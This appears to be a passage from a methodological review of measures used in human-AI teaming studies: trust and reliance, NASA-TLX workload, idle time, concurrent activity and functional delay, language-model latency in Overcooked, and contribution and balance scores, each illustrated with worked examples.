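Using a published scale does not fully solve the problem, because researchers tend to reword it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the items, for instance by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers check that the reworded scale still works.

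Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, used their own scale in a team game. Sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one controlled by an agent, and the team searched a map for hostile targets. At the end, participants answered between 17 and 23 questions about the agent's competence and reliability. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93, but with that many questions, an average correlation of about 0.4 between them is enough to reach it.

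A custom question can be more relevant than a published one. For example, "I could leave a pot to my partner without checking on it" suits a cooking game better than "the system provides security". But researchers can't compare the result with other studies, or know whether a score of 5 is high for that question.

### Does reported trust predict reliance?

Most research on reliance concerns advice, because reliance on advice is easy to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. In most of them, people first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. The first decision is important because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without its help.

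Researchers who use this design usually look at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, and compute three shares:

- the switch rate is the share of those cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer;
- over-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person changed to it;
- under-reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person did not change to it.

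Suppose a person and an AI disagree 20 times, and the AI is right in 14 of them. If the person always switches to the AI's answer, the switch rate is 100 per cent. Under-reliance is zero because the person accepted all 14 right answers, but over-reliance is 100 per cent because they also accepted all six wrong ones. The switch rate alone would make this person's reliance on the AI look ideal.

Reported trust predicts such behaviour, but only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. The correlation with how often they used the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26. The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI within the separate explanation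 conditions, from −0.17 to −0.35, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation.

Other evidence suggests an even weaker link. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who report the most trust don't necessarily rely on automation the most.

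Trust ratings may predict a person's next decision better than they predict differences between people. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people work through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with the person's behaviour on the next problem. In the experiment where doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms, the doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

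These differences are large, but they are between decisions rather than between doctors, and may partly reflect that some doctors were more trusting than others throughout. The design also favoured a strong link, because the doctors had just seen whether the AI was right, gave their rating immediately before the next decision, and were asked about exactly the kind of help they were about to receive. A general questionnaire at the end of a session has none of these advantages.

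People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they distrusted AI because of its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. But they relied on it heavily, and less on human experts whom they trusted more. The paper attributes this to social factors, since students can find an expert harder to approach than a chatbot. Interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show why it is unsafe to infer trust from use.

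Srinivasan and Thomason also tested that inference. They tried several methods of estimating a person's trust from the record of the interaction alone, but none could reliably identify the moments of low and high trust, so researchers still have to ask people how much they trust an agent.

Self-reports have a similar weakness when people rate their own skill. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which participants both rated their knowledge of AI and took a test of it. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055, close to zero. All three studies came from one research programme, so the result may not apply widely. Still, researchers should be cautious about using self-rated experience with AI to explain why some participants rely on an agent more than others.

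Reliance is harder to measure in a team game than in an advice study because players make no initial decision to compare with a later one. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, players have to rely on the agent whether or not they trust it. A trust rating can predict reliance only where players have a choice, as in Counter Circuit. Even there, a player who distrusts the agent may pass it onions because doing so is quicker.

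### NASA-TLX

Most team studies that measure workload use NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate six aspects of a task:

- mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and deciding the task took;
- physical demand: how much physical activity it took;
- temporal demand: how rushed they felt;
- performance: how successful they think they were;
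- effort: how hard they had to work to reach that level of performance;
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

Each NASA-TLX rating is a mark on a line with 21 positions, which researchers convert to a number from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The performance line runs from "perfect" at 0 to "failure" at 100, so a high number means a worse result. Participants who miss this will rate a good performance as a bad one.

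In the original version, participants also weight the six aspects. They see all 15 possible pairs and choose the aspect in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The weight of an aspect is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add up the results and divide by 15, the sum of the weights. The "raw" version omits the pairs, and its score is the average of the six ratings.

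The table shows invented answers from someone who has just played a hectic cooking game with a clumsy agent.

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Frustration | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66, and the raw score is 300 / 6 = 50. The weighted score is higher mainly because this player gave the most weight to time pressure and frustration, which also had the highest ratings, and no weight to physical demand, whose low rating lowers only the raw score.

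The raw version of the NASA-TLX takes 6 answers instead of the weighted version's 21, which matters if people rate several agents. Among the twenty years of studies that Hart reviewed in 2006, some found the raw version more sensitive to differences in workload, some found it less sensitive, and others found no difference. Either version is defensible, but their scores are not interchangeable, so a paper needs to report which one it used.

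Researchers who run keyboard games may drop physical demand because players hardly move. In the example, this raises the raw score from 50 to 58, although the player's experience is the same. Dropping it does little harm when comparing agents within one study, provided that physical demand is the same for all of them, but the score can no longer be compared with those from other studies. Dropping an aspect that varies between agents is worse. If two agents differ only in frustration, by 30 points, their six-item raw scores differ by 5 points, but their scores without frustration are identical.

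Shortening the response range loses detail. The TALENTS study, for example, used seven-point scales for workload, on which one step corresponds to nearly 17 points out of 100, compared with 5 on the original scale. Someone who would have marked 60 for one agent and 65 for another will probably give both a 5 out of 7, so the difference is not recorded. Averaging over many people recovers some of the lost detail, because some participants will be close enough to the edge of a step to choose different numbers. The loss matters most in small studies and when the agents are similar.

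### What a workload rating says about coordination

A low workload rating may mean that the partner took over the right jobs at the right moments, or that it did everything and left the person to watch. Researchers cannot tell from the overall score which happened, so training an agent to reduce workload could produce one that leaves people out.

Two more invented players show how the six separate ratings can help. The first had a helpful partner and a busy but manageable game. The second spent the game looking for something to do while the agent cooked.

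| Aspect | Player with a helpful partner | Player left with nothing to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 10 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 5 |
| Performance | 20 | 70 |
| Effort | 40 | 10 |
| Frustration | 20 | 80 |
| Raw score | 30 | 30 |

Both have a raw score of 30, but the sidelined player was frustrated and felt unsuccessful despite the low demands. Researchers who publish only the overall score omit this difference. Even the separate ratings cannot identify a sidelined player who enjoys the rest and takes credit for the team's points, because that player will give low ratings throughout, just like someone who had an easy game with an excellent partner. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a record of what the person did, such as human idle time, the share of the task during which the person was not acting.

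High workload is also ambiguous. A person may be doing most of the work alone, repairing an agent's mistakes, or working hard in a close and productive exchange with a partner. Coordination itself takes effort, because people have to watch their partner and predict what it will do next. Two cooks who pass ingredients to each other may report more mental demand than two who each run their own pot, even if they make more soup.

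Researchers can check whether workload ratings follow actual demands by setting the demands themselves. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez et al., 2026) uses MATB-II, a NASA simulation in which people do four jobs at once: track a moving target, watch gauges and alarms, keep fuel tanks at the right level and respond to radio messages. Researchers can make these jobs easier or harder, log errors and response times, and see whether a person's workload ratings rise with the load. This is harder to do in a shared kitchen, where how much a person has to do depends on what the partner does.

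### Ratings during and after the task

Most team studies collect ratings after the game or at the end of the session. Bowers and colleagues had participants play four rounds of four minutes and measured trust and workload once, after the last round. Participants could have changed strategy several times by then, and nobody can tell from their answers whether the agent was hard to work with throughout or only in the first round.

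Heron and Lau (2026) point out in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that ratings collected after an interaction reveal little about how trust forms, breaks down and recovers during it. In their pilot study, people solved puzzles with a talking robot and then answered 21 questions. People trusted a robot that offered encouragement and help unprompted more than one that only responded to requests, although there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. We cannot tell from the final questionnaire whether that trust grew steadily or came from one helpful moment. The difference in trust is also uncertain, because the study was small and the researchers could not assign everyone to a robot at random.

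Repeated ratings can capture changes in trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched bricks in one task and counted them in another. Participants filled in the 14-item Trust Perception Scale-HRI four times in each task and also chose whether to give the robot another job. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. After the robot apologized and asked for a second chance, people regained 44 per cent of their trust in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task.

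Most of the recovery in trust came from items about interaction and communication, and less from items about competence. An apology is a form of communication, so part of the recovery may mean only that people noticed the robot had spoken to them. Someone who saw only the average could easily conclude that people believed in the robot's abilities again.

The wording of repeated questions also matters, because a person can trust an assistant overall and still doubt its latest answer. Srinivasan and Thomason asked after each problem how much people trusted the assistant in general, based on everything so far. Other researchers ask how confident people are in a particular answer. The general question is suited to tracking trust over time, and the specific one to explaining a single decision.

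Frequent questions during a task may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would, and so change how they treat the agent. They also interrupt the teamwork. An advice study has a natural pause after each problem, and Hanabi has one after each turn, but a cooking game has none. Pausing a game gives both players time to plan and lets a late partner catch up. Bowers and colleagues stopped their game three times per round to test whether participants knew where the aircraft were and how much damage they had taken, but such pauses would distort any study of timing. Researchers can avoid the interruption by using short games and asking three trust questions and the raw version of NASA-TLX between them, though they still miss whatever people felt and forgot within a game.

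## Timing measures: idle time, overlap and delay

Timing measures don't interrupt the task as questions do, because researchers compute them afterwards from a record of who was acting when. Most studies of fluency use the same four measures from Hoffman: human idle time, agent idle time, concurrent activity and functional delay.

### The formulas and a worked example

A researcher first lists every interval in which the human acted and every interval in which the agent acted, each with a start and an end. For a task that lasts T seconds:

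- human idle time = (T − seconds in which the human acts) / T;
- agent idle time = (T − seconds in which the agent acts) / T;
- concurrent activity = seconds in which both act / T;
- functional delay = sum of the delays at all changeovers / T.

A changeover is a point where one partner finishes an action and the other begins the next. Its delay is the start time of the new action minus the end time of the old one, so it is positive if there is a gap and negative if the second partner starts early. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019), in which a person and a robot put nine workpieces in place, defines all four timing measures in this way, as percentages of total task time.

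Suppose a person and a robot build something together in 100 seconds.

| Partner | Seconds in which the partner acts | Total acting | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0–20, 30–50, 62–80 | 58 | 42% |
| Robot | 18–32, 50–60, 78–100 | 46 | 54% |

Both partners act in seconds 18–20, 30–32 and 78–80, so concurrent activity is 6 per cent of the task. Neither acts in seconds 60–62, which is 2 per cent. The work passes from one partner to the other five times.

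| Changeover | Old action ends | New action starts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to robot | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Robot to human | 32 | 30 | −2 |
| Human to robot | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Robot to human | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Human to robot | 80 | 78 | −2 |

The delays add up to −4 seconds, so functional delay is −4 per cent. Researchers can split this total by which partner was due to start. The robot's three delays sum to −4 seconds and the human's two sum to 0. The human's total is zero because one start was two seconds early and the other was two seconds late. Adding up early and late starts separately avoids this cancellation.

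The split shows which partner started late, but not who caused the delay. In the nine-workpiece task, the robot sometimes stood still because of its collision-avoidance rules, and a person can trigger such a stop by reaching across the table at the wrong moment.

Dividing idle time by the task length T makes tasks of different lengths comparable, but it can mislead if the agent also changes T. A person who waits 42 seconds in a 100-second task is idle for 42 per cent of it. If a better robot cuts the task to 80 seconds and the wait to 36, idle time rises to 45 per cent even though the person waits six seconds less. Seconds are the safer unit if every round lasts equally long, as in most Overcooked studies.

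### How the measures move together

The measures overlap by construction. Subtracting both idle times from the whole task removes the seconds in which neither partner acts twice, so researchers have to add them back once:

concurrent activity = 100% − human idle − agent idle + both idle.

In the example, 100 − 42 − 54 + 2 = 6.

This equation is useful for checking published figures. *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an assembly task in which the robot was idle for 30.83 per cent of the time, the human for 24.33 per cent and both together for 3.86 per cent. Concurrent activity should then be 48.7 per cent, but the paper gives 30.74. If "idle" means idle while the partner works, the four figures should add up to 100, but they total 89.8. The paper also seems to use "functional delay" for the time when both are idle, but functional delay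 is a different quantity because, unlike shared idle time, it can be negative.

Hoffman's 2019 paper analyses the four measures mathematically for partners who take turns. A simple version of such a model has only a few parts. In each round the human works for h seconds and the robot for r seconds. The two delays, one before each partner's turn, add up to D, which is negative if they start early on balance. One round then lasts h + r + D seconds, and the measures follow:

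- human idle time = (r + D) / (h + r + D);
- robot idle time = (h + D) / (h + r + D);
- functional delay = D / (h + r + D).

The table gives the results for a few invented teams.

| Human's turn | Robot's turn | Timing | Round | Human idle | Robot idle | Concurrent activity | Functional delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | Both start exactly on time | 20 s | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
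| 10 s | 10 s | Both start 2 s late | 24 s | 58% | 58% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 s | 10 s | Both start 2 s early | 16 s | 38% | 38% | 25% | −25% |
| 10 s | 20 s | Both start exactly on time | 30 s | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 s | 10 s | Robot 2 s early, human 2 s late | 20 s | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

When both partners start earlier, all four measures improve. If an anticipating robot lowers both idle times, raises concurrent activity and reduces functional delay, these four results may therefore reflect a single improvement. Under strict turn-taking, functional delay equals the sum of the two idle times minus 100 per cent, so it adds no information to them. In the 100-second example, 42 + 54 − 100 = −4.

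In the fourth row, the slow robot affects only the idle times. The person waits for two thirds of the task, although nobody starts late. Human idle time therefore depends on the robot's speed as well as its timing. In the last row, functional delay is the same as for a perfectly timed team, even though the partners overlap in one place and leave a gap in another.

The same dependence makes it hard to vary one measure at a time in an experiment. Weiss and colleagues wanted separate sets of videos to vary concurrent activity and shared idle time, but used one set of three for both to keep the scenes realistic. Across the videos, concurrent activity rose from 28.2 to 36.4 to 48.8 per cent while shared idle time fell from 5.1 to 4.3 to 3.3 per cent. By the equation above, the sum of the two partners' idle times must also have fallen, from about 77 to about 55 per cent. Viewers could have noticed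 any of these changes. The two measures need not move in opposite directions, as Weiss and colleagues point out, since partners who alternate perfectly have neither overlap nor shared idle time.

Outside turn-taking, functional delay is harder to define. When two Overcooked players each run their own pot, one often stops and the other starts, but these events are unrelated, so the delay between them is not meaningful. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, tested MESH, an agent that tries to recognise and match its partner's strategy. Their hypothesis mentioned functional delay, but the measures they computed from the games were the two idle times and concurrent activity.

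### Shared idle time and resource delay

One way to improve functional delay as a measure is to count only changeovers where the second action depends on the first. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) presents a model of joint work for this purpose. The model divides a task into sub-tasks that one partner can do alone, such as fetching an object or sealing a box, and divides each sub-task into actions with a start and an end. Links between sub-tasks record which must happen first. If the human has to seal the box before the robot can deliver it, the delay between sealing and delivering counts. If the two partners fetch different objects from different places, the sub-tasks aren't linked, so the delay between them doesn't count.

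The model also separates idle time spent resting between sub-tasks from idle time in the middle of a sub-task, when one partner needs something from the other. A researcher who wants to improve an agent needs to know which kind is occurring, because better timing only reduces the second.

Isaacson and colleagues proposed two further measures. One is concurrent inactivity (Weiss and colleagues call it concurrent idleness), the time when neither partner acts, which is 2 per cent in the example. They describe it as the worst case for efficiency, because somebody should nearly always be busy in a task that allows parallel work. That is less true in a kitchen, where two cooks who have filled every pot and fetched every dish may have nothing to do until the soup is ready. Their shared idle time is then a sign that they finished early.

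Resource delay applies when one partner passes an object to the other. It is the time the object becomes available minus the time the receiving partner is ready to use it. A positive value means the partner had to wait, which Isaacson and colleagues call blocked. A negative value means the object lay unused until the partner was ready, which they call stale.

Take a robot that packs an object after a person puts it on a table, and takes one second to react in either case.

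| | Person puts the object down | Robot is ready | Robot starts packing | Resource delay | Functional delay in MAD-TN | Ordinary functional delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 13 s | 10 s | 14 s | +3 s | +1 s | +1 s |
| Stale | 10 s | 13 s | 14 s | −3 s | +1 s | +4 s |

The ordinary functional delay runs from the end of the person's action to the start of the robot's. In the stale case this is four seconds, which includes both the robot's late arrival and its reaction time. MAD-TN counts the lateness as resource delay and only the reaction time, measured from the robot's arrival, as functional delay. In the blocked case, the ordinary measure gives one second and leaves out the three seconds that the robot stood at the table. Two studies can report different functional delays for identical events, so researchers have to state which definition they used.

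Like functional delays, resource delays of opposite sign cancel out when added. A partner who is blocked for three seconds and then lets an object go stale for three seconds has a total resource delay of zero. Averaging the absolute values, or reporting blocked and stale time separately, prevents this.

The measure also depends on knowing when the receiving partner was ready. A robot's software can record this, but video of a person standing by the table doesn't show whether they are ready or still thinking about what to do next. Isaacson and colleagues only proposed the measure. Weiss and colleagues later produced videos in which the measured time took up 24.0, 18.0 and 5.8 per cent of the task, so it can be large enough to matter.

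### Action delay and the latency of language models

Action delay, the general idea behind functional delay, is the time between when a teammate could act and when it does. For a software agent in a game, researchers can compute it from the log if they decide in advance which events make an action possible, such as a soup finishing or an onion landing on a shared counter. They subtract the time of each event from the time the agent responds, then average over events.

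An agent controlled by a small neural network normally picks a move at every step of the game, so its action delay comes almost entirely from walking and poor decisions. An agent controlled by a large language model is also delayed by the time the model takes to answer. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this latency as the time from sending the model a request to receiving a "macro action", a whole job such as preparing an ingredient or serving a dish, which a program then turns into single moves. Their game was a harder version of Overcooked with burgers, in which beef burns, orders expire and each step lasts a quarter of a second.

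Latency is one part of action delay, as an invented example shows. A soup is ready at step 100, but the agent is busy and doesn't send its next request to the model until step 104. The model takes four seconds, or 16 steps, so the answer arrives at step 120. The agent then walks for six steps and picks up the soup at step 126. The action delay is 26 steps, or 6.5 seconds: one second before the request, four seconds of latency and one and a half seconds of walking. A faster model would shorten only the latency. The answer is also the best move based on the situation at step 104, and by step 120 the human partner may have taken the soup.

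Zhang and colleagues first had language models play alone, choosing every macro action. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but earned almost no points per action. Some larger models chose well but so slowly that they finished below zero, because the game deducts points for missed orders. All of them did worse than a finite-state machine, a simple hand-written program that moves between fixed states according to rules. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but any model that takes seconds to respond will face the same problem in a real-time game.

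DPT-Agent combines a finite-state machine with a language model. The finite-state machine keeps the agent moving while the language model works in the background, inferring what the partner is trying to do and rewriting the machine's rules. DPT-Agent's advantage over ReAct, a common way of running language-model agents, was greatest for models that take a long time to reason. With OpenAI's o3-mini set to its highest reasoning effort and simple programs as partners, the average score was −43 under ReAct and 55 under DPT-Agent.

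Such a design makes the usual timing measures much less informative. Because the finite-state machine always has something to do, the agent's idle time falls to nearly zero however slow the model is. The model's latency now delays the agent's changes of plan instead. If a human partner stops preparing lettuce at step 200 and the agent only takes over that job at step 260, the agent has been busy throughout, but to the partner it is 15 seconds late. Researchers can measure this delay by logging when the partner's behaviour changed and when the agent's behaviour changed in response, although somebody has to judge what counts as a change.

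In their games with people, Zhang and colleagues gave all four agents they compared a finite-state machine and the same fast model, GPT-4o mini. Yet average scores in one kitchen ranged from 115 with ReAct to 161 with DPT-Agent. Differences in how long the agents stood still are unlikely to explain much of that gap.

Latency also depends on the equipment. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models on their own high-end chips and reached the closed ones through the companies' servers, where the network and other customers' traffic add to the wait. Repeating the study on different hardware or on a different day may produce quite different delays with the same model.

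### What counts as acting

Before applying any of the formulas, researchers have to decide when each partner was acting. In an Overcooked game, for example, they have to decide whether walking to a counter counts as acting. Suppose that in 100 seconds a player spends 20 seconds picking things up and putting them down, 50 walking and 30 standing still. Idle time is 30 per cent if walking counts and 80 per cent if it does not.

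Counting walking as work seems reasonable, because players have to carry the onions, but then an agent that wanders around the kitchen without purpose has no idle time. Zhao and colleagues translated players' moves into seven jobs, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, to identify teams' strategies. A researcher could do the same for timing and count a walk as acting only if it ends in one of these jobs. Even then, a player can carry an onion to a pot that the partner has just filled. Researchers need measures of contribution, rather than timing, to judge whether activity is useful.

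*Grip-that-there* (2021) shows the benefit of a category between working and idling. Sixteen people in virtual reality stacked blocks with a robot arm and tried eight ways of telling the robot, or letting it work out, which blocks to take. The study divided each partner's time into goal-related action, overhead and idling. The person's overhead was time spent moving blocks around without placing them, and the robot's was time spent reaching for blocks it could not place. When people assigned blocks through a menu, overhead took up more than 20 per cent of their time. With only two categories, that time would have been misclassified as productive work or rest.

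The log still wrongly counted some overhead as idle time, because people waited after giving a command to see whether the robot had understood. The study also had no overhead figure for voice commands, because a researcher listened in and passed them to the robot by hand. The timing figures for voice, which most participants liked best, look slightly better than they should compared with those for the menu.

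Studies can also differ on whether a robot is idle while it is perceiving. *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* counted every perception-related action in its assembly task as idle time, including checks for whether the human had finished. Much of the robot's 30.83 per cent idle time was therefore spent waiting for the person. Counting perception as idle time is defensible, but a study that counted it as work would report a much lower idle time for the same robot.

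Where an action ends matters just as much. In *Intuitive & Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman (2022) had a person and a robot arm pack 16 cubes into a shared box. They tracked the person's hand and used its speed to divide each move into reach, grasp, transport, release and retreat phases. They measured functional delay for the robot only, from the end of the person's retreat to the start of the robot's reach.

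The comparison robot made no predictions. It began to reach when the person's hand began to retreat, yet its functional delay was −0.85, apparently in seconds per turn. The negative value is the length of the retreat, which was counted as part of the person's action. If the action had ended when the cube dropped into the box, the same movements would have given a delay of about zero. The negative delay therefore came from how the end of the action was defined, although negative delays are often taken as a sign of anticipation.

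The robot that predicted where the person was reaching had a functional delay of −2.91, and both partners' idle times fell by roughly half. It began its reach about two seconds earlier on each turn, yet the whole task took only about four seconds less, 36.5 seconds instead of 40.7. This is probably partly because, after reaching early, the robot had to pause at its cube until the person's hand began to leave the box. Some of the waiting had moved from before the robot's action to the middle of it, where functional delay does not count it.

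### Tasks that force people to wait

Even perfect partners have to wait in some tasks. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, the player beside the pots must wait for onions, and both must wait for the soup to cook. An idle time of 30 per cent may be excellent there but poor in a kitchen where each player can reach everything.

*Grip-that-there* compared two versions of a block-stacking task. In one, the stacks needed the person's and the robot's blocks in alternation, so each had to wait for the other. In the other, each partner built separate stacks. Surprisingly, with nearly every technique people were idle for longer when the stacks were separate. This is probably because people were faster than the robot, so they finished their own stacks early and were counted as idle until the robot finished. Concurrent activity was also generally higher in the alternating task, probably for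 the same reason.

Idle time after a partner has run out of work is unrelated to coordination. Researchers can exclude it or report it separately from earlier idle time. Otherwise they may conclude that close cooperation reduces waiting when the only cause is that one partner is quick.

Averaging results over several kitchens can hide differences between layouts. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 125 people played one-minute rounds in five kitchens, once with the MESH agent and once with a comparison agent. The MESH agent was idle for less time in all five. Concurrent activity, the time both partners were busy at once, rose in four. Teams served significantly more soup in only two of those four, Forced Coordination and Cramped Room, where players get in each other's way. The increase in soup served was not significant in the other two, Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit.

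To compare kitchens, researchers need to know how much waiting each one makes unavoidable. They could use a planning program to find the least idle time that two perfectly coordinated players would need to make the same number of soups, then subtract it from the team's measured idle time. If the minimum is 25 per cent in one kitchen and 5 per cent in another, a team idle for 30 per cent of the time in both is close to ideal in the first and wasteful in the second. This method assumes that less idling is always better, which researchers dispute for the human partner.

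### Agents slowed to human speed

In the TALENTS game, which allows ten actions a second, the researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed. This is fair to the participants and stops a team from scoring well just because its agent is superhumanly fast, but it also changes every timing measure.

Suppose a researcher counts each tenth of a second in which a player makes no move as idle. A person playing at their top speed of 3.5 moves a second then appears to be idle 65 per cent of the time. If the agent moves in every step, it is never idle, and concurrent activity is 35 per cent, the share of steps in which the person moves. If the agent is slowed to 3.5 moves a second as well, its idle time rises to 65 per cent and, provided the two players' moves fall at unrelated moments, concurrent activity drops to about 12 per cent (0.35 × 0.35), even though neither player has become worse at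 coordinating.

Ignoring short pauses solves this problem. If gaps shorter than half a second count as part of the surrounding activity, both players are active throughout and concurrent activity is 100 per cent. The half-second threshold is arbitrary, so a careful study would repeat the calculation with other thresholds and check that the ranking of the agents stays the same.

An agent can still react faster than a person when researchers limit how often it moves. If it may act on every third step, it can always respond to a change in the kitchen within 0.3 seconds, while a person has to notice the change, decide and press a key. Its action delays will therefore be shorter and more regular than a human partner's, even if it makes the same number of moves. To imitate human timing, researchers would have to delay what the agent perceives as well as limit its moves.

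### Games that wait for every player

The IBTS study avoided differences in speed by using a game that advanced only when every player had chosen an action. An agent therefore gained nothing by acting quickly, and participants lost no points by taking time to think.

However, the rule also removes real-time delay from the data. Suppose that in a team of three the agent chooses its move in 0.05 seconds, one person in 0.4 seconds and the other in two. The step lasts two seconds because it waits for the slowest player. A log that counts steps records all three as acting at the same moment, so it captures neither human hesitation nor the agent's latency. It counts players as idle only when they choose to stand still, so idle time reflects only their decisions.

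That may be an advantage in a study of who does which job, but it is a serious gap in a study of fluency, because the participants still waited those two seconds. They may rate the team as sluggish, and the researchers will find nothing in the log to explain it. With two people in a team, the researchers also can't tell which teammate caused the wait.

Storing the clock time of every key press solves most of this. Each player's wait is then the time from their own choice to the moment the game moves on. In the example, the agent waits 1.95 seconds, the quicker person waits 1.6 seconds, and the slower person does not wait.

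## Measures of who contributes and who depends on whom

Timing measures record when each partner is busy, but a busy partner may add nothing to the result. Contribution measures therefore count the useful steps each partner completed, and interdependence measures count how often one partner used something the other provided.

### Contribution rate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, defined a contribution rate for the burger-making version of Overcooked in which the same group later tested DPT-Agent. A burger needs up to seven key events: cooking the beef, using the beef, preparing the lettuce, using the lettuce, using bread, using a plate, and serving. Each event happens once per burger, and the log shows which player completed it. Then

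agent's contribution rate = agent's key events / (agent's key events + human's key events).

A beef burger takes five events, and a burger with beef and lettuce takes all seven. If a team delivers one of each, and the agent cooks the beef and adds the bread for both burgers and serves one of them, the agent has completed 5 of the 12 events. Its contribution rate is 42 per cent and the person's is 58 per cent.

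The measure counts only events that lead to a correctly delivered burger, so a player gains nothing by chopping lettuce that nobody uses. But it gives no credit for putting out a burning pan, even though nobody can cook on that pan until someone does. If a team delivers nothing, both counts are zero and the rate is undefined. This is probably why Zhang and colleagues, in the DPT-Agent study, list a rate of 0.00 for two agents whose teams averaged −43 and −42 points. A reader could easily take those zeros to mean that the partner did all the useful work.

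The 2024 study compared two versions of a language-model agent, one with an extra module for inferring its partner's intentions. The analysis covered 68 people, who played three games with each version. The module raised the agent's contribution rate by 2 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about one key event per game, since the teams' best scores averaged around 170 points, which takes eight or nine burgers and so roughly 50 key events. Team scores did not differ significantly between versions.

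### Two ways to measure balance

A contribution rate gives one partner's share. To measure how evenly the partners divided the work, researchers can convert the shares into a balance score that runs from 0, if one partner did everything, to 1 for an even split. The simplest version subtracts the gap between the shares from 1:

balance = 1 − |agent's share − human's share|.

The alternative is entropy, which information theory uses to measure how evenly a total is spread. For a team of n members with shares p₁ to pₙ,

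normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n.

Members with no share add nothing to the sum, and dividing by log n makes the maximum 1 for a team of any size. For a 40/60 split, the gap between the shares is 0.20, so the simple balance is 0.80. With base-2 logarithms, log n is 1 for two players, so the normalised entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.97.

| Split | 1 − difference | Normalised entropy |
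|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40/60 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 30/70 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 20/80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 10/90 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0/100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Entropy falls only slightly for moderately uneven splits, then steeply as one partner's share approaches zero. Readers may take an entropy of 0.88 to mean a nearly even split, although one partner did more than twice as much as the other.

The two scores rank any two games in the same order, but they can rank agents differently when averaged over games. Suppose every game with one agent splits 25/75, while half the games with another split 50/50 and half split 10/90. The average simple balance is higher for the second agent (0.60 against 0.50), but average entropy is higher for the first (0.81 against 0.73). Entropy suits studies where the main concern is that a team member ends up with almost nothing to do. It also extends to larger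 teams, where the simple version needs a rule for combining the gaps between members' shares. For pairs, the simple version is easier to interpret, because a score of 0.80 always means that the shares differ by 20 percentage points.

Whichever score they use, researchers should compute it for each game before averaging. If a person does 90 per cent of the work in one game and 10 per cent in the next, the average share is 50 per cent, although neither game was balanced. In one kitchen of the DPT-Agent study, the ReAct agent had an average share of 49 per cent with human partners, with a standard error of 4 percentage points over 32 people. This suggests that individual shares typically lay about 20 points from the average, so many of those games were probably lopsided.

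A balance score also does not show who did more. An agent that leaves 70 per cent of the work to the person scores the same as one that does 70 per cent, so a study should always report each one's share of the work alongside the balance score.

### Initiative and intervention in benchmarks for language-model agents

The key events in making a burger are easy to list, but those in a piece of research or a negotiation are much harder. Some benchmarks for language-model agents therefore measure who takes the lead. Initiative entropy is normalised entropy calculated from each member's share of the "initiative events" instead of their share of the work. A language model labels these events from the session record, so the result depends on what it counts as taking the lead.

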